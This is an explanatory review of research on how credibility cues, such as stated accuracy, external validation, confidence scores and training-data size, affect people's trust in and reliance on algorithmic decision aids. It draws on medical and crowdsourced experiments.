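# How credibility cues such as external validation affect trust in algorithmic decision aids

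## What credibility cues are, and how trust in a decision aid is measured

A decision aid is a tool that gives a recommendation or a risk estimate to a person who makes the final decision. Family doctors use such tools to estimate a patient's chance of cancer, and court officials use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The person who decides can rarely check the tool. A doctor who reads "risk 4%" has not seen the patient records behind the number, and may not find out for months whether the patient was ill. The doctor can rely only on a description of how many patients' records the developers used, who tested the tool, its reported accuracy, and which authority approved it.

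A credibility cue is information about a tool, rather than about the case at hand, that a user may take as a sign of the tool's quality. Researchers study whether cues change what people believe about a tool and what they do with its advice. They also study whether cues help people follow good advice and reject bad advice, which is harder because an impressive description can make people follow a poor tool as readily as a good one.

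### What a user can learn from each cue

The training sample is the set of cases from which developers built the algorithm. Its size matters because an algorithm built from few cases picks up chance patterns in those cases, which is called overfitting. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, demonstrated this with the records of 20,207 trauma patients, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. They built models to predict death from four sensible predictors and ten that were unrelated to the outcome, using samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients, and tested each model on the same patients used to build it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a model built from all the patients scored 0.815, while models from small samples scored from 0.7 to just under 1. The exaggeration almost disappeared in very large samples. A user who knows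 the sample size can therefore partly judge how far to believe the developers' own figures, but does not know whether the patients in the sample resembled the user's own patient.

Internal validation means testing a tool on held-out cases from the same source as its training sample. It catches overfitting but cannot show how well the tool will work in another hospital, where patients may be older or doctors may record symptoms differently. Developers often split one set of records at random and describe the two halves as independent. Collins and colleagues call this a misnomer, since both halves come from the same place.

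External validation means testing a tool on cases from another place, period or population, and it is independent if people other than the developers do it. Of all the cues, this one comes closest to the doctor's real concern, but "validated" means only that somebody ran a test. Collins and colleagues point out that many models still perform poorly after some form of validation, that many validation studies are too small to give precise results, and that performance varies so much between places and periods that nobody can prove a model permanently valid. Users need to know the test's result and setting, but descriptions of tools often omit both.

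Approval shows that an authority judged the tool good enough by the authority's own criteria, which users seldom see and which may not match their needs. Stated accuracy, the performance figure given to users, is the easiest cue to misread, although it seems the most direct.

### Reading a performance figure

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. If 1% of 1,000 patients are ill, a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85% would flag about 8 of the 10 ill patients and about 149 of the 990 who are well.

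| | Tool raises an alarm | Tool raises no alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Healthy | about 149 | about 841 | 990 |

The tool finds 8 of the 10 ill patients. It also flags 15% of the 990 healthy ones, or about 149 false alarms, so only about 5% of the roughly 157 alarms are right. This share, the positive predictive value, is what a doctor looking at an alarm wants to know. It depends heavily on how common the illness is. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients are ill, the same tool would raise 160 true and 120 false alarms per 1,000 patients, and 57% of its alarms would be right.

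Even professionals confuse these quantities. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of breast screening, where a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and a prevalence of 1% mean that only about 7% of women with a positive result have cancer. When researchers gave physicians such problems, the physicians often answered with the sensitivity. A doctor who made that mistake with the tool in the table would take a 5% chance of illness for an 80% chance. Plain accuracy, the share of all patients whom the tool sorts correctly, can also mislead. The tool in the table is right about 85% of the time, but a tool that never raised an alarm would be right 99% of the time.

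Developers of medical tools most often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a tool scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, used ADNEX as a case study. This model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In an external validation on 894 women, its AUC was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval (the margin due to sampling error) of 0.89 to 0.93. Given one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour, the model therefore gives the higher risk to the woman with the malignant tumour about nine times in ten.

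The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. If every ADNEX estimate were divided by 100, a woman almost certain to have cancer would be given a risk below 1% and surgeons would hold back from extensive surgery, yet the AUC would still be 0.91. Van Calster and colleagues therefore hold that no AUC value makes a model useful, because usefulness depends on the consequences of its errors. For ADNEX, clinicians often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each malignant tumour treated properly. Similarly, a positive predictive value of 5% is acceptable when an alarm leads only to a cheap second test, but not when it leads straight to surgery. Deciding how far to follow a tool therefore requires knowing the prevalence of the condition and the consequences of errors, as well as any single performance figure.

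### Trust, reliance and the weight of advice

Trust is a person's belief that a tool will perform well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the advice, such as adopting it or moving an estimate towards it. The two tend to rise together, but not always. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, give several reasons why they can differ. People may do a job unaided despite trusting the tool if a mistake would be serious, or follow a tool they distrust because they are short of time or their colleagues follow it. After reviewing 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people rely on a system when they should. The participants in 20 of those experiments were novices, often crowd workers with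 no stake in the task, so the numbers may not hold in a clinic.

Counting how often people agree with a tool gives a crude measure of reliance, since a person who agrees may have held the same view all along. Most experimenters therefore ask for an answer before they show the advice and again afterwards. Psychologists call this arrangement the judge-advisor system. Where the answer is a number, they compute the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

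weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 10%, sees a tool's estimate of 30% and settles on 20%, the weight given to the tool's advice is (20 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it fully.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, used the measure on 30 students who estimated the dates of 15 historical events, saw another student's estimate, and could revise their own for a cash bonus. In one sample question, about the opening of the Suez Canal in 1869, the first estimate was 1905 and the advice was 1830, so averaging the two would have given an answer within two years of the correct date. The students' mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5, the weight that gives both estimates equal influence. Psychologists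 call this tendency to favor one's own opinion egocentric discounting. Yaniv attributed it to people knowing the reasons for their own opinions but not the adviser's. Students who knew more discounted advice more, and advice far from the first estimate got less weight than advice close to it.

The weight of advice has three limitations. An average of 0.5 can come from a group in which everyone moves halfway toward the advice, or from one in which half adopt it and half ignore it. The measure is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it does not measure the quality of the advice.

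### When more reliance is an improvement

Following a decision aid more often helps only if the additional advice followed is right more often than wrong. Suppose a doctor and a tool disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, so exactly one of them is right in each, and the tool is right in 50. At first the doctor follows the tool 40% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. After reading an impressive description of the tool, the doctor follows it 60% of the time. The doctor now adopts 10 more correct recommendations and 10 more wrong ones, so the patients are no better off. If the rate had risen to 70% for correct advice and only 50% for wrong advice, the doctor would have gained 15 correct decisions and lost 5.

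The comparison is between numbers of cases, so the tool's accuracy also matters. Suppose the tool is right in 80 of 100 disagreements with the doctor. If the doctor shows the same rise from following it 40% of the time to 60%, both when it is right and when it is wrong, she gains 16 correct decisions and loses 4. She makes more correct decisions without getting better at spotting the tool's mistakes. This is the most obvious way a truthful cue can help, because a statement about the training sample is the same for every patient and cannot by itself identify the patients for whom the tool is wrong.

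Several measures distinguish the two kinds of improvement. One pair, which von Felten and colleagues take from earlier work by Max Schemmer and others, covers only cases in which the person and the tool initially disagreed. The first is the share of cases in which the person switched to the tool's answer when the tool was right and they were wrong, and the second is the share in which they kept their own answer when they were right and the tool was wrong. Someone who relied perfectly would score 1 on both. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate of following correct advice by the rate of following wrong advice. For the doctor above, this ratio stays at 1 if both rates rise to 60%, but reaches 1.4 if the rate rises to 70% for correct advice and 50% for wrong advice.

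These tallies judge each decision by how it turned out, and that can be unfair. A doctor who follows a tool on the kind of case where it is nearly always right, and meets one of its rare misses, has not reasoned badly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that such scoring cannot separate a near toss-up between person and tool from a case in which one was clearly the better bet. They propose to compare people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task and has the same information. Researchers first record, for every case, the person's unaided answer, the tool's recommendation and the truth. From these they compute four scores:

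- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the tool or always following the person's own answer.
- The benchmark is the score of a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and picks whichever is likelier to be right.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score open to a rational decision-maker who must follow the tool exactly as often as the real person did.
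- The last score is the one that the real person achieved.

An invented example shows how the scores fit together. A doctor and a tool disagree on 100 cases. The tool is right in 90% of the 50 familiar cases and 30% of the 50 unusual ones. Always following the tool gives 60 correct decisions, which is the baseline. Following the tool in the familiar cases and the doctor in the unusual ones gives 45 + 35 = 80, which is the benchmark. Combining the two can therefore add at most 20 correct decisions to the baseline. The doctor actually follows the tool in 70 cases, 45 familiar and 25 unusual, and on average gets 66 of the 100 right. A rational decision-maker who had to follow the tool 70 times would do so in all 50 familiar cases and 20 unusual ones, and on average get 72 right.

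The doctor's shortfall of 14 decisions has two parts. Following the tool too often accounts for 80 − 72 = 8 decisions, or 40% of the possible gain, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. Following it in the wrong cases accounts for the other 72 − 66 = 6 decisions, or 30%, which they call discrimination loss.

This split changes how experiments are interpreted. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. The original researchers suspected that explanations of the AI's answers did not help because people relied on it too much. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this accounted for very little of their loss in performance. Nearly all of it was discrimination loss, which came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. In another study, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people who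 saw the model's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap of influential words. A general statement about a tool may therefore help with individual cases, plausibly because people who know its accuracy can save it for the cases where they doubt themselves. The evidence is thin, though, because the model was so much better than the participants that a rational person would have gained little by overruling it.

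### Why cues influence people

In 2025 Schlicker and colleagues set out the trustworthiness assessment model, a theory of how people judge whether a tool is trustworthy. It borrows from psychological work on how people judge each other's personalities. People cannot observe a tool's trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues, and the inference can fail at four points. A cue, such as a famous brand, may have little to do with the tool's quality. A relevant cue may be unavailable, as when the developers do not disclose the training data. Users may miss an available cue because it is behind a link they don't click. Or they may notice the cue but give it the wrong weight, like the physicians who mistook sensitivity for the chance of illness.

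Trustworthiness in this model also depends on the user. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of a tool with 85% accuracy, which may help a novice but may make an expert's decisions worse. They class labels and certificates as secondary cues because they pass on somebody else's assessment. The certifier may have had different needs in mind from the doctor's, or may have seen only the figures that the developer chose to share. The model is a conceptual proposal, useful mostly for identifying where to look when a cue misleads.

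There are two main accounts of why people heed cues. Economists treat cues as signals. A developer knows more about the tool than the buyer does, and anyone can claim quality, so a claim is informative only if it would cost too much to fake. This idea is central to signalling theory, which dates back to the economist Michael Spence in 1973. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) summarises the theory's prediction that costlier signals are more credible. External testing is a credible signal because a developer with a bad tool would pay for the test and then fail it, whereas printing "95% accurate" on a brochure costs the same whether the tool is good or bad. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, accordingly urge the industry to favour "expensive" cues such as audits, thorough documentation and certification by established boards, though they concede that the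 expense could shut out small firms.

A seal's cost does not make it reliable if its issuer does little checking. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes the case of TRUSTe, a company that certified the privacy practices of websites. In a 2009 study, Benjamin Edelman found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Economists call this adverse selection, because the firms that sought the seal were those with the most to gain from appearing trustworthy.

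Psychologists describe cues as shortcuts. In their account, people can judge a message by examining its content or by applying a rule of thumb to its surroundings, and they use the rule of thumb when they lack the time, knowledge or motivation to examine the content. Liao and Sundar apply this to AI systems. A user who sees a regulator's certificate may apply the rule that authorities are usually right and follow the tool's advice without looking at it closely. Relying on such a rule can be reasonable. Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if developers use it truthfully, it is relevant to the tool's real qualities, and it leads the intended users to an accurate judgement. A busy doctor who follows a warranted cue saves effort at little risk.

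The accounts are compatible, but they predict different experimental results. If people read cues as signals, they should discount a boast that takes no effort to make and give more weight to a test by outsiders. If they use cues as shortcuts, an unsupported claim may sway them as much as a result that was hard to obtain, and cues should have the strongest effect on people who are hurried or know little about the subject.

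Research on human advisers gives a first idea of how large the effects of credibility cues are. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants. People moved their judgements 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The description was the only characteristic that independently predicted how far people moved when the researchers tested it together with others, including age, gender and culture.

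Bailey and colleagues regard a weight of 50% as rational, because averaging two independent estimates usually reduces error. That holds when judge and adviser are about equally accurate. A real expert deserves more than half the weight and a real novice less, so people appear to respond to credentials in the right direction but give experts too little weight. However, they were responding only to a description of the adviser. If the description is false, the same 16-point difference makes them rely less on good advice or more on bad advice.

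An adviser's track record also matters. Across four studies in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly and revise it unevenly, so an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. Yaniv later summarised the work as showing that participants could tell good advisers from poor ones but still discounted advice from both.

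How much of this applies to algorithms is uncertain. Kostopoulou's (2026) review, *Advice taking in medical decision making*, reports that clinicians often prefer their own judgement to a statistical algorithm, but that people in other studies have preferred algorithmic advice to human advice. No study has yet directly compared how clinicians respond to the two kinds of advice.

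## A stated accuracy figure: the speed-dating experiments and their successors

A tool's quality can be summarized in a single percentage, such as "90% accurate". Developers normally measure accuracy on held-out cases, which the tool did not learn from, while users care about the cases they will bring to it. Users therefore have to decide how far to follow a tool with that stated accuracy, and whether it will be as accurate for them. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how people without special training handle both questions, and later researchers have reused their task and measures.

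### Predicting second dates

Yin and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and asked them to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, they saw facts about both people, such as age and field of study, and one person's ratings of the other on qualities such as attractiveness and sincerity. Subjects predicted whether the rater wanted a second date, saw a model's yes-or-no prediction, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose this task because it needs no expertise and dating websites already use such models.

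The first experiment had 1,994 subjects. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy. The others read that the researchers had tested it on "a large data set of speed dating participants" and found it 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate. They saw that figure again beside every prediction. All subjects saw the same 40 predictions, so differences between the groups had to come from the stated figure. The figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that reached those accuracies on 500 held-out speed daters but made identical predictions for the 40 dates.

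After 20 dates, a screen showed each subject their own score and the model's for those dates. The model's score was 80% for everyone. This was its observed accuracy, although the subjects never learned which of its predictions had been wrong.

Yin and colleagues measured behaviour in two ways. The agreement fraction is the share of all dates on which the subject's final answer matched the model's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the subject adopted the model's answer. It is the better measure of reliance because it excludes dates on which the subject and model already agreed. At the end, the subjects also rated their trust in the model from 1 to 10, once for each half of the experiment, so they rated the first half from memory and after seeing the scores.

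### Before and after the scores

In the first half, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the others did. People who had read 60% or 70% behaved much like those who had read no figure. According to He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, final answers agreed with the model about 75% of the time with a low figure or none, and about 80% with a high one. With a low figure or none, people switched in about 30% of disagreements. The stated figure explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched, so most of that variation had other causes.

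In the second half, after the scores, that share fell to 1.4%. For self-reported trust, it fell from 4.9% to 0.8%. Yin and colleagues could still detect the effect of the stated figure on all their measures, so He and colleagues go too far when they write that observed accuracy cancelled it out. Half the subjects could earn 10 cents for each correct answer on top of a flat $1.50, and they followed the model about as often as the rest.

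All the groups followed the model more after seeing the scores, even those who had read that it was 95% accurate and then learned that it had scored 80%. If people had compared those two figures, these groups should have followed it less. Yin and colleagues found that the data best fitted the idea that people compared the model's score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 subjects had done as well as the model in the first half. Among people who had read that the model was 60% accurate and scored between 60% and 80% themselves, the switch fraction rose by 15 points without bonuses and 11 points with them. Subjects saw both scores at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of learning that the model was good from the effect of learning that their own guesses were poor.

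In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model predicted either 11 or all 20 of the first 20 dates correctly, and its stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. Before the scores appeared, people switched to the model's prediction more often if they had read the 90% figure. Afterwards, the stated figure still affected people who had seen a perfect score, but Yin and colleagues found no significant effect among those who had seen 11 out of 20.

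A third experiment, with 1,042 people, used stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, a wider gap than before. This time the stated figure still had an effect after people had seen the scores, however well the model had done. The researchers suspect that the wider gap explains the difference. In the second half of this experiment everyone judged the same predictions, so the researchers could measure the effect of observed accuracy directly. The better the model had done in the first half, the more often people switched to its answers, whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

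### How much should 20 cases count?

People in these experiments gave a lot of weight to a score from 20 dates. Whether that was reasonable depends on how similar the 20 cases were to those in the developers' test. Suppose a developer reports that a tool was right on 900 of 1,000 held-out cases, and a doctor then sees it get 14 of 20 patients right. If the two sets of cases are alike, the doctor should pool them, which gives 914 correct out of 1,020, or 89.6%, only slightly below the reported 90%.

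The same calculation can be written with S for the number of cases that the stated figure is worth:

estimated accuracy = (S × stated accuracy + new cases right) / (S + number of new cases)

With S = 1,000, the result is 89.6%. A doctor who treats the developer's figure as worth only 10 cases (S = 10) gets (9 + 14) / 30, or 77%.

Pooling is wrong if the doctor's patients differ from the developer's. Even a small sample can give evidence of this, because a tool that is right 90% of the time would get 14 or fewer out of 20 only about once in 90 tries. Suppose the doctor initially thought there was a 20% chance that the tool was right only 70% of the time in this clinic. Exactly 14 correct answers are about 22 times as likely from a 70% tool as from a 90% tool, so that result would raise the 20% chance to 84%, and the doctor should then expect the tool to be right about 73% of the time. A doctor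 who initially put the chance at only 1% should expect it to be right about 86% of the time.

The user is right to weigh the 20 cases heavily if there was already good reason to doubt that the developers' test results would carry over, such as a lack of external validation. Otherwise, 20 cases are too few to count for much, and they may be unusual, for instance if a doctor checks the tool only on puzzling patients.

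The speed-dating subjects were sometimes right to disregard the stated accuracy. A 90% model would get 11 or fewer out of 20 only about six times in 100,000, so people who had read 90% and then saw that score had good reason to doubt the figure. They had much less reason in the first experiment, because a 90% model gets 16 or fewer out of 20 about 13% of the time, yet the stated figure's influence still shrank by about three-quarters. After a perfect score, people seem to have relied on the stated figure too much. A 60% model would almost never get 20 out of 20, so those who had read 60% should have disregarded that figure, but they still followed the model less than those who had read 90%.

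These comparisons are rough, because Yin and colleagues recorded what people did and how much they trusted the model, but did not ask them to estimate its accuracy. In a yes-or-no task, people's beliefs about a model's accuracy can change without changing their behaviour. Someone who is right 55% of the time, and cannot tell their good guesses from their bad ones, should adopt every answer from a model that is 60% accurate, just as they should from one that is 90% accurate. Changing the stated accuracy should change that person's behaviour only if the figure crosses 55%. In practice, people switched to the model's answer somewhat more often when the stated accuracy was high, but still rejected many of its answers.

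### Knowing one's own accuracy

A stated accuracy is hard to use if people don't know how accurate they are themselves, so Yin and colleagues suggest that people try a task unaided before they start to use a model. In a later series of experiments, psychology students in Sydney could learn how accurate they were. They judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting, and they knew that the algorithm offering advice was right 70% of the time. Without help, the students were right about 95% of the time on easy clouds but did little better than chance on hard ones. The best policy was to ignore the algorithm on the easy clouds and follow it on all the hard ones.

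In one experiment, 162 students could request the advice by pressing a key and waiting one second. They did so on about 8% of easy clouds and between 30% and 40% of hard ones. The higher rate came from students who had practised on hard clouds beforehand and seen how badly they did. In the next experiment, 65 students regularly saw their own scores beside the algorithm's, with separate scores for easy and hard clouds. They requested advice on about half of the hard clouds and got 64% of these right. Following the algorithm every time would have given them about 70%, but an explicit hint that this was the best policy did not significantly increase how often they requested advice.

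The students thus combined one general figure with their own sense of which clouds were hard. The side-by-side scores only partly explain this selectivity, because students were already selective without them, and regular reports of their own scores had made no overall difference to requests in the earlier experiment. Some students said they wanted to compete with the algorithm. The task also made it easy to be selective, because people could see at once which clouds were hard, whereas a doctor may feel sure of a diagnosis and be wrong.

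### Adding the model's confidence

Many models can attach a confidence score to each prediction, estimating how likely it is to be right. In principle this is more useful than an overall accuracy figure, because it can differ from case to case. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, used the speed-dating task again to study how people respond when they have both confidence scores and accuracy figures. Their 1,224 subjects saw a stated accuracy of 60% or 90%, an observed accuracy of 55% or 95% after the first 20 dates, and confidence scores that were either all between 0.5 and 0.8 or all between 0.8 and 1. The researchers used the earlier measures and also asked subjects, after every date, to estimate the chance that the model's prediction was correct.

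The model's confidence scores affected these estimates but little else. Among subjects whose model was right on 55% of the first 20 dates, high confidence scores raised the estimated chance by 7.2 points before any feedback, but Rechkemmer and Yin found no reliable effect on how often people followed the model. A stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised the estimate by only 2.7 points but raised the switch fraction by 5.5 points. The researchers suspect that people treated accuracy as a fact and confidence as a guess. They also point out that subjects, who gave their estimates on the same scale as the confidence score, may have started from the number on the screen without believing it.

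After the feedback, observed accuracy had by far the largest influence on behaviour. Rechkemmer and Yin found that the better observed score raised switching by 0.75 standard deviations (the usual measure of how much people differ), while the better stated figure raised it by 0.19. Confidence had no detectable effect. A high stated accuracy led people to switch more only if they had also seen the model do well.

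Confidence scores were of little use in this experiment, so subjects who largely ignored them lost little. Each subject saw a model that was either confident throughout or unconfident throughout, so the scores could do little to separate its good predictions from its bad ones. For three of the four models that supplied the predictions, the link between confidence and correctness on the 40 dates was also too weak to be statistically significant. According to Rechkemmer and Yin, earlier work by Zhang and colleagues did find that people trusted a model more on the predictions where its confidence was higher. They also cite experiments by Suresh and colleagues in which people sometimes followed a wrong recommendation even though the performance information beside it gave reason for caution. In those experiments, the ability to use confidence scores varied with skill in mathematics and logic.

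### Explaining the percentage

Perhaps people make poor use of an accuracy figure because a percentage means little to them. To test this idea, He and colleagues asked 281 people to decide whether to approve ten loan applications. Each person made a decision, saw the system's recommendation and decided again. One group saw the recommendation alone, and another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group read the figure with a comparison to something familiar: the five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains or the protection that the AstraZeneca vaccine gave against covid.

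Neither the figure nor the comparisons significantly changed how often people followed the system. The first two groups got 54% and 55% of the final decisions right. The group with the comparisons got 48%, which was significantly worse. The system was right on seven of the ten applications, so every group would have done better on average by accepting every recommendation. A second study, in which 248 people each saw comparisons from several fields, did not produce appropriate reliance either.

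He and colleagues conclude that a familiar comparison can make the accuracy figure easier to understand without improving decisions. Their evidence for better understanding is limited. People who knew the subject of the comparison well said they understood the system better, but the study did not test whether they did, and they may have differed from other participants in other ways. Opinions about the subject of the comparison could also affect trust in the system. One participant distrusted the system because they thought weather forecasts were usually wrong. Other participants knew nothing about French trains.

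The researchers suggest that people overrated their own ability to judge loans. This is plausible, because 20 people in a pilot without advice got only 43% of the decisions right, and the procedure had no step where people learned their scores. But the main study did not measure how good people thought they were. A simpler explanation is that 75% accuracy is not impressive enough, since the speed-dating subjects did not react to 60% or 70% either.

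People's general attitude to automation predicted their reliance on the system better than their experimental group did. Those more inclined to trust automated systems adopted more of the correct recommendations but kept fewer of their own correct answers. Their decisions were better on balance because the system was more accurate than they were.

### Does any number persuade?

In the speed-dating task, stating a low accuracy figure had no more effect than stating none. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, got a more worrying result. Their subjects, also from Mechanical Turk, had to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. People can hardly do this unaided, and a group that tried was right 51.1% of the time. The model was right on 87% of the test reviews. Groups of 80 people saw the model's answers with different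 statements about its accuracy, most of them false, and each person judged 20 reviews.

| Statement beside the model's answer | Final answers that agreed with the model | Final answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 61.9% |
| About 50% accurate, "correct 5 out of 10 times" | 66.8% | 65.1% |
| About 50% accurate | 74.5% | 70.1% |
| About 60% accurate, with the same kind of explanation | 74.3% | 69.6% |
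| About 60% accurate | 76.9% | 72.7% |
| About 70% accurate | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| About 87% accurate (true) | 79.6% | 74.6% |

People who read that the model was 50% accurate agreed with it 10 percentage points more often than people who read nothing about its accuracy, even though 50% is no better than chance when there are two possible answers. Raising the stated figure to the true 87% added only another 5 points. Most of the increase therefore came from stating a figure at all.

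Adding the words "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed most of the rise in agreement, probably by helping people see that 50% means guessing. The same kind of explanation had much less effect with the 60% figure, where agreement stayed about 10 points above its level when no accuracy was stated.

Other additions to the screen had similar effects. In some groups Lai and Tan highlighted the words that most influenced the model, and agreement rose to 78.7%. When they highlighted words at random, it still rose to 73.4%, close to the result for a stated accuracy of 50%. These results fit the account of cues as shortcuts better than the account of cues as signals, because an accuracy of 50% is no better than chance and so gives people no reason to trust a model.

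People who read the model's true accuracy figure followed 81.1% of its correct answers and 69.8% of its wrong ones, compared with 65.1% and 60.0% for people who saw its answers without an accuracy figure. The gap between the two rates was roughly twice as large for those who read the figure, so it may have helped them be a little more selective. They also followed about 10 percentage points more of the wrong answers, but their decisions were still more accurate overall because the model was right so often.

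Differences in procedure and wording may explain why low figures worked here but not in the speed-dating task. The speed-dating subjects had to commit to an answer before they saw the model's. Lai and Tan's subjects saw the model's answer immediately and had almost no ability at the task themselves, so they may have been more willing to accept any encouragement to trust it. Yin and colleagues also told subjects that the model had been correct on the stated percentage of people in the data set, which resembles the explanation that helped Lai and Tan's subjects with the 50% figure. Neither account has been tested directly, and that explanation had only a weak effect at 60%, so wording is probably not the whole answer.

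Training may reduce the need for such cues. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) used written guidelines or worked examples to teach people how the model told genuine reviews from invented ones. Invented reviews, for instance, tend to mention the name of the city, because people who were never at the hotel have fewer particular places to describe. After this training, people working alone got about 60% of the reviews right. With help during the task they got more than 70%, which was no real improvement on the best result of the 2019 experiment. But trained people did about as well with only coloured highlights on words typical of genuine and invented reviews as they did with stronger forms of help.

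### Learning from results one at a time

The speed-dating subjects received one summary after 20 cases. Users of ordinary software more often see successes and failures one by one, and may use the same system for very different tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied this with 240 people who had a simulated AI system to help them check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. The system's accuracy was fixed for each task at a level typical of that kind of work. In each of ten rounds per task, people chose whether to use the system's answer, learned whether it was correct, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the system was to be right in future.

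The researchers compared these ratings with the formula for pooling old and new cases given above. They estimated S, the number of cases a person's opening belief was worth, by asking beforehand what the person would think after one correct or one incorrect answer. People's ratings moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula implied. If the formula implied a rise from 70% to 74%, for example, the typical rating would have risen to about 72%.

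People also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Those who ended a task with a rating 10 points higher began the next with a rating 3 to 4 points higher, although accuracy at grammar is a poor guide to accuracy at planning a trip. A truthful accuracy figure for one kind of work could similarly mislead people who apply it to another, though the experiment dealt with beliefs formed from experience. These beliefs were the main influence on whether people used the system's answers.

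The average combines ratings that moved with many that did not. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the ratings did not change at all after feedback. Those that did change moved, on average, about 95% as far as the formula implied. Because the researchers selected these ratings for having moved, the 95% figure does not prove that people reason almost perfectly once they pay attention. An unchanged rating may also come from someone who changed their mind slightly but did not bother to move the slider.

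People were more likely to change a rating when the result surprised them, for example when a system they rated highly made a mistake. AI literacy scores did not predict who kept the same ratings throughout a task. People who never changed a rating in all 30 rounds started with an average error of roughly 30 points, about the same as the others. Their error had not improved by the end of a task, while the others had reduced theirs to 21 points.

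This seems to contradict the speed-dating experiments, where people reacted strongly to a small amount of experience, but the form of the feedback may explain the difference. Yin and colleagues tallied the results for their subjects and showed the total beside each person's own score, while people in the 2026 experiment had to form an impression from individual results. Biswas and colleagues propose testing running summaries of performance to help people learn. They also cite a 2024 study by Ahn and colleagues as evidence that feedback on results can affect trust more than explanations of how a model works. But a running summary of only a few cases would be unreliable, like any small sample, and after 20 cases it would need a warning about how much the score could still change.

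## The size and quality of the training data: choosing between described algorithms

Descriptions of decision aids often include a number of cases, such as "based on the records of 50,000 patients". The meaning of that number depends on whether the developers used the cases to train the tool, which affects how well it performs, or to test it, which affects how precisely they can estimate its performance.

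### What a number of cases means

More training cases usually make an algorithm more accurate, because they reduce overfitting. Each additional case helps less than the one before, and no number of cases makes up for facts that the records leave out. Suppose a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend would be wrong about 33% of them even with unlimited records, and is wrong about 37% when developers train it on 1,000. If quadrupling the records halves the avoidable 4 points, the error falls as follows:

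| Training records | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 4,000 | 35% |
| 16,000 | 34% |
| 64,000 | 33.5% |
| 256,000 | 33.25% |
| 1,024,000 | about 33.1% |

The first 63,000 extra records reduce error by 3.5 points, and the next 960,000 reduce it by less than 0.4. Real tools differ from this invented one in how quickly the gains shrink. Models that interpret photographs, for example, usually need far more cases than models that combine a few facts about a person.

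For test cases, a standard formula gives the margin of error:

accuracy ± 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of test cases)

The result is a 95% interval. If developers repeated the test many times with fresh cases, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the tool's true accuracy. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many cases. A tool right on 90 of 100 test cases has an interval of about 84% to 96%, while one right on 9,000 of 10,000 has an interval of about 89.4% to 90.6%. A buyer who compares a tool that scored 90% on 100 cases with one that scored 88% on 10,000 therefore cannot tell which is better.

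The advertised size of a dataset can be much larger than the number of cases that matter. If only 100 of 100,000 test patients are ill, the estimate of how often the tool detects illness rests on those 100, and a result of 90% has a wide 95% confidence interval of 84% to 96%. Similarly, a face-recognition system learns less from ten photographs of one person than from photographs of ten people. A US regulator has accused one company of inflating the number of faces in its training data.

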